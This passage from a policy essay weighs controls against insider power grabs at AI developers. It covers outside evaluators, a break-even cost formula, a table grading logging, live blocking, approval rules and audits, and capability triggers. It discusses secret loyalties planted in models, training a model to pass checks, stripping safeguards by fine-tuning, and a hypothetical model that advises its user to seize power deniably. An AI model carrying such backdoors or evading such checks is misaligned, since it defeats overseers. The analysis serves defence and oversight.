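These evaluators can examine and publish, but they cannot halt a training run or give orders. The fear that outside bodies will dominate a developer therefore has little support so far. The evaluators are more likely to be too weak, because developers choose them and set their terms, and some depend on developers for money. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should do this job.

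METR has shown that it will publish unfavorable findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR has also raised about $71 million in commitments, which should make it harder for any single developer to pressure it. But evaluators are also targets. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

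Bank supervision is a less reassuring precedent than Amodei's comparison suggests. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request and found that its examiners had deferred too much to the banks they worked in. Those examiners had legal authority and did not need the banks' invitation. METR's staff have no such authority, and they will eat lunch with the people they assess. Rotating them would reduce the risk of capture, but each newcomer would need months to understand the company.

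Even an evaluator willing to criticize a company can hold it only to rules it has accepted. Anthropic has only recommended that controls bind the chief executive, so if METR found that he regularly used a guardrail-free model by himself, it would have no broken commitment to report.

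## Weighing each control against its cost

METR can hold Anthropic only to rules that the company has adopted, which leaves open which rules are worth adopting. Critics and proponents both want to prevent power grabs, and both accept that controls cost something. They disagree about:

- how likely an insider is to attempt a power grab with a real chance of success;
- how much a given control would lower that chance;
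- whether courts, regulators and journalists would catch an attempt in time to stop it;
- how much research time and money the control would use up;
- how much new risk would come from the people who administer it.

Each of these is a crux, meaning that someone who changed their mind about it could reach a different verdict. The verdict can also differ between controls. Someone who thinks a power grab is very unlikely may still accept a log that adds little burden. Someone who fears a power grab may reject a rule because it gives a security chief too much power.

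### A break-even calculation

Suppose a package of controls wastes 5% of a developer's $8 billion annual research budget, costing it $400 million a year. Suppose also that without the controls, the chance of a successful power grab from inside the company is 0.1% a year, or about 1% over a decade, and that the controls remove a fifth of that risk. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

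The controls then lower the yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points, or 0.0002. Dividing $400 million by 0.0002 gives $2 trillion, so the package is worth its cost if a power grab would do more than $2 trillion of harm. That is less than a month of American economic output. In general, the break-even harm is

C / (p × r − a),

where C is the yearly cost, p the yearly risk without the controls, r the share of it that they remove, and a the yearly risk that their administrators add.

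| Yearly risk (illustrative) | Share removed (illustrative) | Added by administrators (illustrative) | Yearly cost (illustrative) | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One fifth | None | $400 million | $2 trillion |
| One in a million | One fifth | None | $400 million | $2 quadrillion |
| 0.1% | One fifth | 0.01 percentage points | $400 million | $4 trillion |

The result depends far more on the risk than on the cost. Halving the cost halves the break-even harm, whereas lowering the risk from 0.1% to one in a million multiplies it by 1,000, to more than 60 years of American output. Two people who agree on the cost can therefore still disagree about whether to adopt the controls. Confidence in courts and regulators lowers the estimated risk. If they would stop half of the power grabs that would otherwise succeed, p halves and the break-even harm doubles.

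The risk from administrators works differently because it is subtracted from the controls' benefit. If administrators add as much risk as the controls remove, no harm is large enough to justify the package. In the one-in-a-million case, administrators who added 0.01 percentage points would create 500 times the risk that the controls removed. But a sceptic can't easily claim both that a takeover is that unlikely and that administrators add that much risk, because administrators are insiders too, and most of the obstacles that make a takeover by a chief executive unlikely would also stop a head of security.

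Better inputs are hard to find. Davidson's 10% is not a yearly estimate of the risk from insiders. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from power centralisation by 2030 at 11%, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. That category covers much more than power grabs by insiders, and the figure is also a judgement. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers often disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold and about the values of the main quantities, which makes risk analyses hard to use for comparing policies.

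The level of risk also varies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from building AI depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a set probability of disaster. A company with an independent board and staff who talk openly starts from a lower risk than one whose founder controls everything, so the same set of controls could be justified at the second company but not at the first.

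### Pricing self-government

Money is a poor measure of what a power grab would destroy. If an illegitimate ruler kept the factories running, national output might not fall, and an economist who counted only output would find no harm. A survey could ask people what they would pay to keep their vote, but rich people would offer more than poor people, and future generations living under the regime could not answer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that California and New York statutes measure catastrophe by casualties and damage, so they leave out the same loss.

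Treating the loss as infinite doesn't solve the problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that safety engineers combine a hazard's probability with its severity, and that even a negligible chance of total disempowerment makes the severity look infinite. Any control would then be justified, even one that ended research altogether, but so would abolishing the control if its administrators might seize power themselves.

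British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Someone still has to judge what counts as grossly disproportionate, but whoever wants to leave the precaution out has the burden of proof.

Similar difficulties arise when economists estimate how much to spend on preventing extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that an ideal planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if that risk is near the low end of experts' estimates. The model doesn't cover power grabs by insiders, but it shows how including a very large harm in the calculation can justify almost any expense.

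Lawyers disagree about whether to weigh costs against benefits at all. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against" regulating AI now for existential risks, because rules would delay its benefits. It contrasts him with Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who thinks regulators facing a possible catastrophe should choose the least costly way to reach their goal. Both are discussing government rules, but Sunstein's method also suits a company, because it compares controls with one another and doesn't require putting a monetary value on self-government.

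Suppose a $400 million-a-year package of controls removes 0.02 percentage points of risk, and logging alone removes 0.01 of those points for $40 million. The rest of the package then costs $360 million, nine times as much, to remove the other 0.01. A developer that looked only at the whole package would miss this, so it should compare each control's cost with the additional risk it removes once the cheaper controls are in place.

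### The controls one by one

Preventing power grabs is a legitimate aim, so every control passes the first part of the proportionality test. The table shows how each control does on the remaining parts. Parts of a verdict marked "Evidence" are supported by measurements or documented cases, mostly from other fields, while nobody has tested the parts marked "Judgement".

| Control | What it prevents | Milder alternative | Main cost | Who gains power | Verdict and basis |
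|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, with some rules trained into the models | Casual or opportunistic misuse | A written policy alone | Wrongful refusals, mainly for safety researchers | Whoever writes the rules and grants exemptions | Proportionate (judgement) |
| Logging with later review | Plots that take many sessions | Logs that stay sealed until someone complains | False alarms, cautious researchers, records that a court can demand | Log readers | Proportionate if the chief executive cannot hide his own sessions (evidence on late discovery and on abuse by readers; judgement on benefit) |
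| Live blocking | Single acts that nobody can undo | Log review the next day | Interrupted work | Whoever sets the blocking rules | Proportionate for a short list of acts (judgement) |
| Second approval for guardrail-free models | Secret use by one person | Access through a logged interface | Short waits for a few people | Second approver | Proportionate (judgement) |
| Second approval for all research | Removal of safeguards during routine work | Automatic tests of every fine-tuned model | Long waits for nearly everyone | Approvers, over the whole research agenda | Disproportionate (evidence on cost; judgement on benefit) |
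| Separation of duties and code review | One person planting a secret loyalty | Human review only of code that affects final training | Duplicated work, which grows as AI writes more code | Reviewers and team heads | Proportionate for final training runs, doubtful for all code (evidence on cost; judgement on benefit) |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Release of a tampered model | Checks of training data alone | Access for auditors, possible delays | Auditors, slightly | Proportionate if auditors see the training data (evidence from experiments) |
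| Internal and external audit of the controls | Rules that exist only on paper | The company's own reports | Staff time, risk of leaks | Auditors and evaluators | Proportionate (evidence from corporate fraud; judgement for AI) |
| Board committee | Suppression of complaints by the chief executive | A hotline to the existing directors | Directors' time | Committee members | Proportionate (judgement) |

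The evidence for these judgments is mostly about what similar controls cost, how people abuse their access, and how long companies take to notice problems. None of the judgments comes from a test of whether a control stops a power grab, so critics are right that the benefits are largely unproven, though the same is true of nearly every precaution against an event that has never happened.

The evidence is most direct for the audits. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors rarely detected a secret loyalty when they could only question the model, while checks of the training data did much better. Forethought cites an earlier exercise with a similar result. This counts somewhat against Anthropic's decision to drop its routine check of training data, although the company's other reviews may look for the same problems.

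Public reporting is milder than most of the controls in the table, but weak on its own. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, who designed a detailed template for reports on internal use, warn that such reports cannot replace technical safeguards and that their value is limited by regulators' ability to assess them.

### Reading the logs later or blocking at once

Forethought says that later review helps significantly only if a plotter has to get many bad responses out of a model. If the chief executive who spends three weeks planning a campaign against four legislators holds two sessions each working day, and reviewers recognise one improper session in ten, they have about a 96% chance of catching him at least once in 30 sessions (1 − 0.9³⁰). On average, they would first catch him in the tenth session, at the end of the first week. These illustrative figures assume that each session gives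 reviewers an independent chance of catching him, but a plotter who disguised every request in the same way would be more likely to escape detection.

The same reviewers would have only a 10% chance of catching someone who needs a single session. If that session sends a model's weights outside the company, discovering it the next morning is also too late, and only live blocking would help.

Live blocking takes more staff time than reviewing alerts afterwards, because every false alarm stops somebody's work. In the earlier example of 20 false alarms a day, reviewing them afterwards takes 20 hours of staff time. If the system instead stops the researcher for two hours each time while a reviewer spends half an hour on the case, the daily total is 50 hours. Live blocking also gives the people who write its rules much more power, since they can halt research, not just read about it.

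A developer can get most of the benefit by blocking only acts that are both rare and hard to reverse. These might include copying weights to an outside machine, switching off the logs, and changing a model after its final tests. Few researchers do any of these in a normal week. The developer can allow everything else and review it afterward.

### Approval for a few models or for all research

Requiring a second person to approve access to guardrail-free models affects few people if the company keeps access narrow, and it helps guard against a temptation. Forethought imagines a leader who has no plan to seize power until he uses a very capable model without safeguards. The model's output recommends seizing power as the best way to reach his goals and includes a way to plausibly deny any wrongdoing. Under an approval rule, he would first have to give a colleague a reason for wanting that model.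 He could lie, but the colleague would be a witness to what he said.

Logged access through an interface is less restrictive than requiring a second signature, and it might deter misuse almost as well if someone independent reads the log. The case for a second signature is therefore strongest where no independent person reads the log, such as at a company whose log readers all report to the chief executive. The second approver would also need to report to someone other than the chief executive.

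Extending the rule to all research would close a gap, because fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from an ordinary model. But researchers would have to wait for permission many times a week. Overworked approvers would probably sign requests without reading them, just as reviewers at the software company let more code through unread when the volume grew. The approvers would also gain a say over every project in the company.

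Forethought mentions two milder ways to deal with the gap. The company could log all fine-tuning, or automatically test each fine-tuned model to see whether it still follows the rules. Forethought concedes that someone might train a model to pass the test. But the test takes no one's time unless a model fails, so it is a much better first step than universal approval. Delaney and colleagues would have companies report how many people can fine-tune models and how many can use versions with reduced safeguards. Those counts would quickly show whether a narrow rule covers most of the danger.

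### Controls that tighten with capability

Many critics object to bearing the burden of controls now to protect against systems that do not yet exist. Capability triggers can narrow this dispute by bringing a control into force only once models can do some specified thing. A sceptic who believes that models will never be able to replace a research team loses almost nothing by accepting strict controls that start only if they can. Proponents get a commitment from the company's leaders before those leaders know whether they will want to escape it.

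Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends broader protections at higher thresholds. At its lower thresholds, for help with chemical and biological weapons, the recommendations cover theft and misuse by customers. They extend to malicious insiders only at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* applies the same idea to law with a "regulatory ladder", in which requirements rise with risk. It says today's models need transparency and basic oversight, while later ones need more rigorous outside testing and stronger incident reporting. For the most advanced systems, it suggests rules closer to those for nuclear energy or finance.

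A company may notice that it has crossed a threshold only after the danger has begun. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI's own work. The company compares the new pace with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models, and it may take months to tell a real change from a lucky release. Anthropic can act on a forecast instead, as it did in November, but it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised the definition in April and July.

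The threshold is also an imperfect measure of the risk of a power grab. Anthropic wants it to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and since July it has said that a steady overall pace of progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. But a chief executive's need for accomplices depends on how many people still do the work. A company that had automated nine-tenths of its research could meet neither part of the definition and still have few potential witnesses left.

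Who judges whether a model has crossed the threshold is an equally serious problem. The chief executive helps approve the risk reports and is also one of the insiders whom the strictest controls would restrain. Anthropic requires a full outside review if it both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and withholds important information from the public version of its report. Unless the trust asks for a review earlier, none is guaranteed until the company has decided that the model crossed the threshold, which is the decision that most needs checking.

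These objections are reasons to use several triggers and to let outsiders judge at least one of them. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. These could be based on how many people can use a model, or on how long staff have had a model that the public lacks. Delaney and colleagues put that period at roughly six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. If its staff keep using those models, the pause will prolong their exclusive access while protecting the public from misuse by customers.

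A calendar date is the simplest trigger because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed a goal for testing its own safeguards, almost three months before the deadline. That goal concerned weapons-related misuse, not insiders, but the result suggests that dated targets can get safety work done early.

The break-even figures also help in deciding whether to start early or late. Introducing the illustrative $400 million package six months too soon wastes $200 million. Introducing it six months too late, when the yearly risk is 0.1%, gives up 0.01 percentage points of protection. At a harm of $2 trillion the two mistakes cost the same, and at $20 trillion the delay costs ten times as much. Cheap controls should therefore start well before the trigger, beginning with logging, because nobody can go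 back and record last year's sessions. There is a stronger case for postponing rules that make people wait.

### Observations that would change minds

A record with no power grabs would be weak evidence about how likely an attempt is. If five developers went ten years without one, that would be 50 company-years, which by the usual rule of thumb rules out only yearly risks above about 6% per company. A yearly risk of 0.1% and one of one in a million would both fit that record. Early signs would be more informative, such as an executive asking for an account without logs or an unexplained training run that removes safeguards. A confirmed case of a leader using an unreleased model against political opponents should lead almost any sceptic to raise their estimate. Proponents should lower theirs if tests showed that internal models gave insiders few capabilities beyond those of public models.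 Delaney and colleagues want developers to report this comparison.

A company could stage plots to test how much a control achieves. Trusted staff would try to obtain a model without guardrails or plant a hidden loyalty in one, making 20 attempts with the control and 20 without it. If 16 attempts succeeded without the control and 15 with it, proponents should give it up, but if successes fell from 16 to four, critics should be impressed. The staff would need permission to give orders in the chief executive's name, because otherwise the exercise would test only whether the control stops junior staff.

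The same exercises could measure whether after-the-fact checks come in time, by comparing how long discovery took with how long the plot needed. Outside bodies have a further handicap, since *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that it is sometimes unclear whether purely internal use triggers regulatory duties. Proponents should reconsider if an investigator uncovers serious internal misuse early and without the company's own logs, and critics should be less confident if another discovery takes weeks, as it did with the Medicare access.

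How much a control slows research is the easiest disagreement to settle. A developer could introduce an approval rule in half its research teams, chosen at random, and after three months compare the two groups' finished experiments and hours spent waiting. Critics would have little to object to if the rule reduced finished experiments by less than 1%, while proponents should look for a milder rule if the reduction were above 5%. Those limits are judgements, but both sides could agree on them before seeing the results.

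A company could also test how far its administrators can be trusted. An outside evaluator could send log readers a fake order from the chief executive's office to search the sessions of an employee who had complained about the chief executive, then count how many refused or reported it. Regular figures on improper searches and on refusals overturned on appeal would provide further evidence. Critics would have much less reason to fear administrators if most reported the order, but if most obeyed, the company should fix the problem before giving them more records to read.
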